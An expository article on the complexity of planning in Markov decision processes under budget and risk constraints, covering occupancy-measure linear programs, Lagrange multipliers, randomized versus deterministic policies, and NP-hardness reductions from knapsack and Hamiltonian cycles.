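# The computational complexity of constrained and risk-sensitive planning in Markov decision processes

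## Markov decision processes, policies and measures of computational difficulty

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions whose consequences depend partly on chance. At every step the process is in one of finitely many states. The planner chooses an action and collects a reward, and the process then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. MDPs are a standard tool in operations research, artificial intelligence and the verification of computer systems. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2024) notes that the rewards can represent time, energy or any other cost or benefit.

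The classic task is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Computers can do this in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. But two policies with the same expected reward can have very different worst outcomes, and many planners must also stay within a budget or avoid an unacceptable loss. Adding such a requirement sometimes leaves planning polynomial and sometimes makes it intractable. The result often depends on details that look minor: which policies the planner may use, how rewards add up over time, and how numbers are written in the input.

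### The model and its policies

A finite MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $B$. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that must find the fastest route on which it will not run out of fuel.

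There are four usual ways to turn the rewards along a run into a single payoff $R$:

- finite horizon: the sum of the rewards over a fixed number $H$ of steps;
- discounted: the infinite sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, so that later rewards count for less;
- until a goal: the sum up to the first visit to a goal state (researchers call the task of optimizing its expected value the stochastic shortest path problem);
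- long-run average: the reward per step in the limit.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Stationary policies depend only on the current state, Markov policies on the state and the time, and history-dependent policies on everything observed so far. Any of them can be deterministic, specifying one action in each situation, or randomized, specifying a probability distribution over actions. Policies that depend on the state and the running total of costs are an intermediate kind that matters a great deal for budgets. Such a policy becomes stationary once the planner redefines the state as the pair (state, total so far), called an augmented state.

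### Bellman's principle

Suppose a driver wants to minimize expected travel time. At the first junction, the driver can take the ring road, which takes 5 minutes and leads with equal probability to the north bridge or the south bridge, or the town road, which takes 12 minutes and always leads to the north bridge. From the north bridge, the rest of the trip takes 10 minutes. From the south bridge, the driver can take a motorway, which always takes 20 minutes, or a ferry, which takes 10 minutes with probability 0.4 and 30 minutes with probability 0.6, for an average of 22 minutes.

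The driver should work backward from the last decision. At the south bridge the motorway is better, so the rest of the trip takes 20 minutes from there, and it takes 10 from the north bridge. The expected total is therefore $5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 20 = 20$ minutes by the ring road and $12 + 10 = 22$ by the town road, so the driver takes the ring road. The second decision does not depend on the first, because the minutes already elapsed add the same amount to every remaining option.

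This is the optimality principle that Richard Bellman used in the 1950s. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, write it for $n$ remaining steps as

$$v_n(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{n-1}(s') \Big\}, \qquad v_0(s)=0,$$

with $\gamma = 1$ if there is no discounting. An MDP with 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps has $3^{200}$ deterministic Markov policies, roughly $10^{95}$. The recurrence finds a best one in 20 rounds of some 300 multiplications each. It also shows that the planner loses nothing by ignoring history and never tossing a coin: for a finite horizon some deterministic Markov policy is optimal, and for a discounted infinite horizon some deterministic stationary one.

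Over an infinite horizon, the number of rounds needed depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. According to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), a survey from 1995, this number is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and bits and in $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is large when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Linear programming removes the dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$. Polynomial-time methods also exist for the expected payoff until a goal is reached and for the expected long-run average payoff.

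If the driver instead aims to arrive within 24 minutes, the best action depends on the time elapsed as well as the place. At the south bridge after 5 minutes, the ferry is now the right choice, because it gives a 40% chance of being on time, while the motorway means arriving after 25 minutes, which is certainly late. After only 3 minutes, the motorway is right, because it means arriving after 23. A table with one entry per place is therefore no longer enough. Most risk measures lead to the same problem. The expected value of a total is the average of the expected values computed at the next step, and Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision*, trace the problem to most risk measures lacking this property. Without it, an optimal policy may have to depend on the history or randomize.

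### Budgets and risk, in one formula each

In the table below, $R$ is the total reward, $C$ is the total cost and $C_t$ is the cost up to time $t$. The right-hand column applies each formula to a commuter whose cost is measured in minutes and whose reward is the negative of that cost. Higher values are better for all risk measures, following the convention of Hau and colleagues.

| Requirement or objective | Formula | For the commuter |
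|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost constraint | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le B$ | Trips take at most 40 minutes on average |
| Almost-sure constraint | $\Pr(C \le B) = 1$ | No trip takes more than 60 minutes |
| Anytime constraint | $\Pr(C_t \le B \text{ for every } t) = 1$ | At no point on the way have more than 60 minutes gone |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr(C > B) \le \delta$ | At most 5% of trips take more than 40 minutes |
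| Variance | $\mathrm{Var}(R) \le v$, or maximize $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$ | Travel time differs little from day to day |
| Value-at-risk (VaR) | $\inf\{z : \Pr(R \le z) > \alpha\}$ | The time that separates the slowest 5% of trips from the rest |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) | $\sup_z \{ z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(z-R,0)] \}$ | The average time of the slowest 5% of trips |
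| Entropic risk measure | $-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$, with $\beta>0$ | Each further minute of delay weighs more than the last |
| Nested risk measure | $v_n(s) = \max_a \{ r(s,a) + \rho(v_{n-1}(s')) \}$ | The rest of the trip gets a fresh risk adjustment at every stop |

In the last row, $\rho$ is a risk measure applied to the random next state $s'$. The criteria in the rows above it are static, meaning that they measure the total once, from the start. Almost-sure and anytime constraints coincide when no cost is negative, but can differ otherwise. For example, if refuelling counts as a negative cost, a car's total fuel cost for a trip can be within the limit even though the running total exceeded it halfway.

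These aims can rank the same options differently, as in a commuting problem from *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014). An employee can drive, cycle or try the train. Driving is quick unless traffic is heavy, which happens one time in ten. The train gets the employee to work in 37 minutes with probability 0.9; otherwise the employee waits 3 minutes and tries again, with the same probability of success each time. The last column is calculated from these probabilities.

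| Policy | Expected minutes | Chance of more than 40 | Longest possible | Average of slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 | 10% | 71 | 71 |
| Bicycle | 45 | 100% | 45 | 45 |
| Train, waiting as long as it takes | 37.3 | 1% | no limit | 40.7 |
| Train, but back home for the bicycle after three delays | 37.3 | 1% | 58 | 40.7 |

An employee who wants the lowest average travel time drives. One who must arrive within 40 minutes on 95% of days takes the train. One who must never need more than 60 minutes can safely cycle, which takes 45 minutes every day, but the policy with the lowest expected time under that guarantee is to try the train and go home for the bicycle after the third delay. This policy is deterministic but not stationary, because the action chosen on the platform depends on the number of delays so far. In the CVaR column, the slowest 5% of train journeys consists of the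 1% that take longer than 40 minutes and four percentage points of the 9% that take exactly 40 minutes. CVaR is exactly the average over all outcomes at or below the VaR only when no outcome has to be split in this way, and the formula in the table accounts for the split.

### Decision problems, reductions and classes

Complexity theory mostly studies decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions. For example, "find the best policy within budget" becomes "is there a policy with expected reward at least 10 whose cost never exceeds 60?" A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, so if A is hard, B is too. A problem is hard for a class when every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete when it also belongs to the class.

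- P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time.
- NP contains those in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as with a completed Sudoku.
- PP contains those that a coin-tossing polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability above one half, by however slim a margin; a typical member is whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a logical formula.
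- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPTIME contains those that an algorithm can decide in time $2^{p(n)}$, where $p$ is a polynomial and $n$ the length of the input.

Each class includes the one before it: P ⊆ NP ⊆ PP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that expected-reward planning is P-complete for discounted rewards, rewards until a goal and long-run averages, so fast parallel algorithms for it probably do not exist. The classes above NP are relevant because policies may depend on history. A deterministic stationary policy lists one action per state, and an algorithm can check its expected reward and cost in polynomial time, so the list serves as the short proof that NP requires. A history-dependent policy may need a list of exponential length, so there may be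 no short proof to check.

An EXPTIME-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P ≠ EXPTIME. NP-hardness rules out such an algorithm only if P ≠ NP. That question was still open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ. Five days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that VP ≠ VNP means no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix.

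### How the input writes its numbers

Piribauer and Baier use the customary measure of an MDP's size, which is the number of states plus the lengths of all its probabilities and weights in binary. A number can be exponentially larger than its length in binary. A weight of 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits, but a planner that tracks accumulated weight up to that value must distinguish a million possible totals.

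The obvious algorithm for budgets tracks totals. To find out whether some policy reaches a goal within $\ell$ minutes with sufficient probability, Randour and colleagues build a larger MDP whose states are pairs (state, minutes so far), with one extra marker for totals over $\ell$. They then maximize the probability of reaching the goal without that marker. With a limit of 60 minutes, each original state becomes 62 states. Measuring the same trip in microseconds raises the limit to 3.6 billion, which fits into 32 bits, but each original state then becomes about 3.6 billion states. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the values of the numbers but can be exponential in their number of digits.

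Even for plain expected reward, the complexity of planning over a finite horizon $H$ depends on how $H$ is encoded. The problem is P-complete when $H$ is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP. Balaji and colleagues proved that it becomes EXPTIME-complete when the input gives $H$ in binary, which settled a question open since 1987. Bellman's recurrence then needs exponentially many rounds, and the values can halve at every round until writing one down takes exponentially many digits. The proof starts from the question of whether an exponential-time computation halts and encodes the machine's memory in a few integer counters. It then simulates the counters with formulas built from addition and maximum, reduces those formulas to the problem of being in a target state after exactly $H$ steps, and reduces that problem to planning for expected reward.

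An NP-hard problem that has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is weakly NP-hard, since its difficulty comes from large numbers alone. The standard example is the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items of the greatest total value within a weight limit. Computing a table of the best value for each possible weight solves it quickly when the limit is a small number. A strongly NP-hard problem stays NP-hard even when all numbers in the input are small, as the travelling-salesman problem does when every distance is 1 or 2. Strongly NP-hard problems have no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP.

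### Settling for nearly optimal

Weak hardness often still allows a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in the input size and in $1/\varepsilon$. For the knapsack problem, the scheme rounds the item values. Suppose there are 50 items, each light enough to fit on its own, and the most valuable is worth $V$. The scheme can then round every value down to a multiple of $V/500$. Each item loses less than $V/500$, so any selection of items loses less than $V/10$ in total. This is at most 10% of the optimum, which is at least $V$ because the most valuable item fits on its own. After rounding, every total value is a multiple of $V/500$ and at most 25,000 times that unit, so a table of the smallest weight for each total is short, however many digits the original values had.

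Rounding rewards this way loses some reward but never breaks the budget. Rounding costs is riskier, because a policy that appears to meet the budget after rounding may actually exceed it. A bicriteria approximation therefore allows two tolerances, one for falling short of the best value and one for overrunning the budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses both an additive overrun, where the cumulative cost can reach $B+\varepsilon$ at any moment, and a relative one, where it can reach $B(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the relative version turns a 60-minute limit into 63. The first tolerance can be zero. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) obtains policies worth at least as much as the best policy that keeps to the budget, with an overrun of at most $\varepsilon$. An overrun may be acceptable if it means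 arriving three minutes late, but not if it means running out of fuel.

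## Constraints on expected cost and their solution by linear programming

The mildest budget constraint limits the average cost, $\mathbb{E}[C] \le B$. Single runs may then exceed the budget if lower-cost runs offset them. With discounted payoffs, planning under any number of these constraints still takes polynomial time, provided that the planner may randomize and the same discount factor applies throughout. The method is linear programming, which maximizes a linear function of several variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. It works because the planner first chooses how often to take each action in each state, then converts those frequencies into a policy.

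### The occupancy linear program

Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution of the starting state. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$x^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

These numbers add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, because step $t$ contributes $\gamma^t$. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in them:

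$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x^\pi(s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x^\pi(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected payoff for every reward function, as Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) note in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*.

Visits to a state $s'$ have two sources. Some runs start there, and others arrive from the state of the step before, with a weight smaller by the factor $\gamma$. Every occupancy measure must therefore satisfy one flow equation per state:

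$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a).$$

The converse also holds: every nonnegative solution $x$ of these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. To find it, let $d(s) = \sum_a x(s,a)$ and set

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{d(s)}$$

wherever $d(s) > 0$, with an arbitrary action elsewhere. Writing $P_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, the flow equations become $d = \mu + \gamma\, d P_\pi$. This system has exactly one solution, and the discounted state visits of $\pi$ satisfy it too, so $x = x^\pi$. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the same argument to show that memory is unnecessary here. Given any history-dependent policy, one can compute its occupancy measure and read off a randomized stationary policy with the same expected reward and costs.

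With $K$ costs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and budgets $B_1,\dots,B_K$, the planning problem is now

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\ & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_a x(s',a) - \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) = \mu(s') \quad \text{for every } s',\\
& \sum_{s,a} c_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le B_k \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K.
\end{aligned}$$

The linear program has one variable per state-action pair, one equation per state and one additional row per constraint. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the whole task takes polynomial time even when the input gives all numbers in binary. The planner doesn't need to track a running total, because the expected total cost is the sum of the expected costs of the individual steps. Switching a budget from minutes to microseconds adds about 26 bits to each rescaled cost and budget, whereas it multiplies the number of states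 in the algorithm that tracks totals.

This argument requires a common discount factor, because a single occupancy measure no longer determines all the payoffs when constraints discount at different rates. Szepesvári cites Eugene Feinberg's 2000 proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether any stationary policy is feasible when there are $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints, all with distinct discount factors. Szepesvári also listed as open whether, for a common and fixed discount factor, an algorithm can solve the problem in a number of arithmetic operations that does not grow with the length of the input numbers.

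### An example with one state

Suppose there is a single state with two actions. The safe action has reward 1 and cost 0, and the risky action has reward 3 and cost 1. The discount factor is 0.9 and the discounted budget is 4. Write $x_S$ and $x_R$ for the two variables. The process always returns to the same state, so the flow equation is

$$x_S + x_R = 1 + 0.9\,(x_S + x_R), \quad\text{that is,}\quad x_S + x_R = 10.$$

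The budget constraint is $x_R \le 4$, and the objective is $x_S + 3x_R = 10 + 2x_R$. The optimum is therefore $x_R = 4$ and $x_S = 6$, with a reward of 18. Dividing $x_R$ by the total $x_S + x_R = 10$ gives a policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.4 at every step.

There are only two deterministic stationary policies. Always playing safe earns 10 at no cost. Always taking the risk earns 30 but costs 10, which is far over budget. The best feasible one thus earns 10, and the right to toss a coin is worth another 8. A planner who insists on deterministic policies faces a harder computation as well as a lower reward, since McMahan notes that finding the best one is NP-hard in general. (A planner who can count steps could replace the coin by a timetable of risky steps.)

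### How much randomization a constraint requires

The feasible set of the flow equations is a polytope whose vertices are the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies. A linear objective attains its maximum at some vertex, which is why an unconstrained planner never needs to randomize. A budget constraint cuts through the polytope and creates new vertices, which generally belong to randomized policies. In the example, one such vertex is $(6,4)$, on the line between $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$.

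The number of nonzero variables at a vertex shows how much the corresponding policy randomizes. Adding a slack variable to each budget row, equal to the unspent part of that budget, gives a program with $|S| + K$ equations in nonnegative variables. Its feasible set is bounded, so if any policy meets the budgets, some vertex is optimal. At a vertex, the coefficient columns of the positive variables are linearly independent, a standard fact that Kallenberg (1983) uses in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*. Each column has $|S| + K$ entries, so at most $|S| + K$ columns can be independent, and at most $|S| + K$ variables are positive.

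Suppose first that the policy reaches every state. Each state needs at least one positive variable, which accounts for $|S|$ of the positive variables and leaves at most $K$ for additional actions. If the policy never reaches some states, the columns of the positive variables have zeros in those states' rows, since a nonzero entry would mean that the policy reaches them. The same count then applies to the reached states alone. Hence $K$ constraints need at most $K$ extra randomized choices. With one constraint, the policy randomizes in at most one state, between two actions. If the policy does not exhaust a budget, that constraint's slack variable is positive and takes one of the $K$ places, so the constraint adds no randomization.

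In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove the same bound for countably many states. Denardo and colleagues instead describe the optimum as a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic stationary policies, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. The planner draws one of these policies at the start and keeps to it forever. In the example, the planner has a 0.4 probability of drawing the policy that always takes the risk and a 0.6 probability of drawing the one that always plays safe. The expected reward and cost are again 18 and 4.

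The two versions differ greatly, however, in the costs of individual runs. If the planner tosses the coin at every step, the discounted cost of a run has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the planner tosses it once, a run costs 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Both versions have the same occupancy measure, so the linear program cannot distinguish them.

The constraint also averages over starting states, so the best action in a state can depend on how likely the process was to start elsewhere. By contrast, an unconstrained MDP has one policy that is optimal for all starting distributions. In an example of Szepesvári's, only the first step counts. A planner who starts on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the main reward and subtracts 1 from a second reward whose average must not fall below zero. A planner who starts on the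 right collects 1 of each. If half of all runs start on the left, the planner can always move right, because the runs that start on the right offset the loss. If 80% start on the left, a planner who starts there must stay with probability at least 0.75, and if all runs start there, the planner must always stay.

### Multipliers and the duality gap

Another approach is to put a price on cost. For a price $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, let

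$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \big\{ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - B) \big\}.$$

To compute $g(\lambda)$, one solves an ordinary planning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$ and adds the constant $\lambda B$ to its optimal value. For a policy within budget, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the constrained optimum for every $\lambda \ge 0$. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such bound and the optimum.

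For randomized policies the gap is zero whenever some policy meets the budget. This follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, which pairs the occupancy program with a second program of equal value:

$$\min_{v,\ \lambda \ge 0}\ \sum_s \mu(s)\,v(s) + \lambda B \quad \text{subject to}\quad v(s) \ge r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \ \text{ for all } s,a.$$

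For a fixed $\lambda$, the smallest $v$ that satisfies these inequalities is the solution of Bellman's equation with reward $r - \lambda c$. In the example, the inequalities reduce to $v \ge 10$ and $v \ge 10(3-\lambda)$, and the minimum of $v + 4\lambda$ is 18, at $\lambda = 2$. This $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the optimal reward rises with the cost limit. Raising the limit from 4 to 5, for example, raises the reward from 18 to 20. If only deterministic stationary policies are allowed, the lowest bound is still 18 but the optimum drops to 10, leaving a gap of 8.

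Even though there is no duality gap, finding the right multiplier $\lambda$ and then solving the ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$ can fail to solve the constrained problem, as the one-state example shows. Szepesvári calls the assumption that this method works the scalarization fallacy.

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Policies that maximize reward minus $\lambda$ times cost | Their reward | Their cost | Bound $g(\lambda)$ |
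|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always risky | 30 | 10 | 24 |
| 1.9 | always risky | 30 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 2 | every policy | 10 to 30 | 0 to 10 | 18 |
| 2.1 | always safe | 10 | 0 | 18.4 |
| 3 | always safe | 10 | 0 | 22 |

At the correct multiplier both actions have a priced reward of 1, so all policies tie. These include the constrained optimum, but also the policy that always takes the risk, whose cost is two and a half times the budget. A standard solver returns a deterministic policy, which in this problem is either infeasible or worth 8 less than the constrained optimum. Slightly changing the multiplier does not help, because the answer jumps from one extreme to the other. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy breaks even, but only the equal mixture is safe if the opponent adapts. The multiplier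 narrows the search, because an optimal policy uses only actions that tie for best under the priced reward, but the planner must still mix those actions so that the cost meets the budget.

Learning algorithms often adjust the multiplier while they train the policy, raising it when the cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should change quickly and the policy slowly. In a simulation with one state and two actions, only the slowly changing variable settled at its optimum. When the policy changed quickly and the multiplier slowly, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes. Averaging over the swings is one known remedy. Szepesvári found that nearly all the learning papers of the time used a fast policy and a slow multiplier, but he had not seen a complete proof that the arrangement he recommends works.

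### Origins and long-run averages

Linear programs for unconstrained MDPs date from 1960, when d'Epenoux published one for discounted rewards and De Ghellinck and Manne published others for long-run averages. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) traces the study of constraints to a chapter on state-action frequencies in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. Derman's book led to Kallenberg's 1983 monograph, which gives linear programs with added constraints for several payoffs. Its introduction describes linear programming as the only technique then known for such problems. The standard reference today is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers occupancy measures, multipliers and the number of randomizations.

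Kallenberg's work with Hordijk was mainly about long-run averages, where stationary policies may no longer be enough. Derman had shown that they suffice if each deterministic stationary policy has a single recurring set of states, which the process eventually enters from any start. Without this condition they can fail, as one of Kallenberg's examples shows. State 2 gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process can never leave it. State 3 gives no reward, and the planner can stay there or move to state 2. From state 1 the planner can move to state 2 or state 3. The process starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16, and the expected long-run share of time in state 2 must not exceed 1/2.

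The optimal policy moves from state 1 to state 2. In state 3, it moves to state 2 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never moves after that. The share of time in state 2 is then $\tfrac14 + \tfrac3{16} + \tfrac19 \cdot \tfrac9{16} = \tfrac12$. A stationary policy that leaves state 3 with positive probability will eventually leave it, so every run ends up in state 2 permanently, which violates the limit. A stationary policy that never leaves state 3 achieves at most 7/16.

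A linear program with a second set of variables still computes the optimal value. But Kallenberg's general procedure for extracting a policy goes through every deterministic stationary policy, which Kallenberg says requires a prohibitive number of calculations. Discounted problems do not have this difficulty, because a simple division converts each solution of the program into a stationary policy.

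### Can a single reward replace a constraint?

Szepesvári argues that the reward hypothesis fails for limits on expected cost, at least if the states and actions stay the same. The hypothesis, proposed by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. If this were true of budgets, a designer could write the constraint into the reward and use ordinary planning. But every reward function has a deterministic stationary policy among its optimal ones. In the one-state example, a reward that makes the 40% policy optimal must give both actions equal value, which makes every other policy optimal too, so no reward function makes the 40% policy the only optimal one.

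Requirements that must never fail are different. If some policy in a finite discounted MDP is certain to avoid a forbidden state, a large enough penalty for entering that state makes every optimal policy avoid it. The penalty may have to be very large. For example, if an action gains 1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of leading straight to the forbidden state, the penalty must exceed roughly a million. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) proves a similar result, giving conditions under which the best policy for a designed reward also solves a constrained control problem. The designer must know an upper bound on the cumulative control cost and drop the extra reward that guides the agent toward its goal. Both conditions are awkward in practice, so the paper also gives a guide to reward design.

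A designer can also penalize the policy's expected cost when it exceeds the budget. In the one-state example, a penalty of $\rho \max(0, \mathbb{E}[C] - 4)$ gives exactly the right policy for any $\rho$ above 2. A quadratic penalty $\rho \max(0, \mathbb{E}[C] - 4)^2$ gives an expected cost of $4 + 1/\rho$, which is always over the budget. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as $\rho$ goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink can be exact at a finite value. It adds that large coefficients make training noisier and can make the policy overly cautious. Neither penalty is a reward in Sutton's sense, because each depends on the average cost over all runs, which no single step determines.

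Fixed penalty coefficients are even harder to justify with neural networks. In the occupancy program, the constrained optimum at least ties for best at the correct multiplier. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) gives a one-dimensional problem with a concave objective where this fails, and no penalty coefficient recovers the constrained minimum. Coefficients can also be hard to interpret. In an experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the researchers tried weights from 0 to 1 on a penalty for entering lava, and the smallest nonzero weight, 0.01, already brought lava visits close to their minimum. This was partly because of how they combined the signals. The rate of lava visits responded gradually to the weight when they converted each signal into an advantage (how much better than average an attempt did) before adding them.

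Szepesvári still concludes in favour of single-reward research, because methods that keep adjusting the multiplier reuse ordinary MDP techniques, so better techniques also help constrained planning. Whether a designer should use a price or a limit depends on what is known in advance. If extra fuel is for sale at a known price, reward minus price times fuel is the true objective, and a budget would only restrict the planner needlessly. If the requirement is a limit, a price that works today may fail when the rewards change. With a price of 2.2 in the one-state example, the planner always chooses the safe action. If the risky reward rises from 3 to 3.5, the same price makes the planner always choose the risky action, at a cost of 10, whereas the constrained program still keeps the expected cost at 4.

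## Deterministic policies and strict budgets: why exact planning becomes NP-hard

The linear program for expected-cost constraints works because the planner may randomize. If the planner must choose one fixed action in each state, the problem is NP-hard, even with one constraint and one decision per run, because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case.

### A knapsack inside an MDP

Suppose the process starts in one of $n$ states, each equally likely. In state $i$ the planner either takes item $i$, for reward $v_i$ and cost $w_i$, or skips it, for zero reward and cost. The process then ends. A deterministic policy is a set of items to take. Its expected reward and cost are the set's total value and total weight, each divided by $n$. If the expected cost may not exceed $W/n$, the feasible deterministic policies are exactly the sets that fit into a knapsack of capacity $W$.

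Suppose three items have values 10, 6 and 5 and weights 5, 4 and 3, and the capacity is 7. The last two items together weigh exactly 7 and are worth 11, while the first is worth 10 and leaves no room for another. The best deterministic policy therefore has a total value of 11, or an expected reward of 3.67 in the MDP. A randomized policy can always take the first item, skip the second and take the third with probability 2/3. The total weight is then $5 + 2 = 7$ and the total value is $10 + 3.33 = 13.33$, for an expected reward of 4.44. Randomizing in effect lets the planner pack fractions of items, and the best fractions are easy to find by taking items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight until the capacity runs out. At most one item is split, consistent with the rule that one constraint needs randomization in at most one state.

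Backward induction fails for the deterministic planner even though each run has only one decision. Whether the planner should take the third item depends on what it would do in the other two states, which the same run never visits. McMahan describes the general obstacle as a cyclic dependency, in which the value of a decision can depend on the costs of concurrent decisions as well as earlier ones.

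This reduction applies to every class of deterministic policies, because a run with one decision has no earlier history for a policy to use. It works for a finite horizon, and also for discounted payoffs if the process moves to a state without rewards or costs after the decision. It proves only weak NP-hardness, because it relies on large numbers and Knapsack has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm.

### Reasons to give up the coin

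Planners sometimes accept the lower reward of a deterministic policy for practical reasons. In *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Schmalz and Trevizan (2024) mention aviation rules that may not permit random choices, ethical objections in medicine, and the difficulty of coordinating several agents that all act randomly. They also give a toy problem in which a traveller wants to spend as little money as possible while using, on average, at most 5 units of fuel and 5 of time.

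| Speed | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The best randomized policy goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. On average it uses 2.6 units of money, 4.2 of fuel and 5 of time. But every trip breaks one of the limits, because the slow trip takes 7 units of time and the fast one burns 9 of fuel. The only deterministic policy within both limits travels at medium speed and costs 7 units of money. It also keeps every trip within the limits, but only because nothing else in this example is random. If actions have random effects, a deterministic policy that meets the limits on average can still exceed them in a given run.

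### Hamiltonian cycles

Constrained planning can also be hard for reasons other than large numbers. In *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, Eugene Feinberg (2000) linked it to the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph has a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. His MDP has one state for each of the $n$ nodes and one action for each arc, and every action moves the process along its arc with certainty.

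Let the process start at node 1 with discount factor $\beta$. A stationary deterministic policy always leaves a node by the same arc. If it first returns to node 1 after $k$ steps, it returns again after $2k$, $3k$ and so on, and its discounted number of visits there is

$$1 + \beta^k + \beta^{2k} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\beta^k}.$$

If the policy never returns to node 1, its discounted number of visits there is 1. A policy that first returns after $n$ steps must have passed through all $n$ nodes, because a policy that repeats another node first will cycle forever without reaching node 1. So if a constraint fixes the discounted visits to node 1 at $1/(1-\beta^n)$, the only stationary deterministic policies left are the Hamiltonian cycles. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) states Feinberg's theorem in this form: the graph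 has a Hamiltonian cycle if and only if the flow equations and this constraint together have a vertex whose $n$ positive variables trace out a Hamiltonian cycle.

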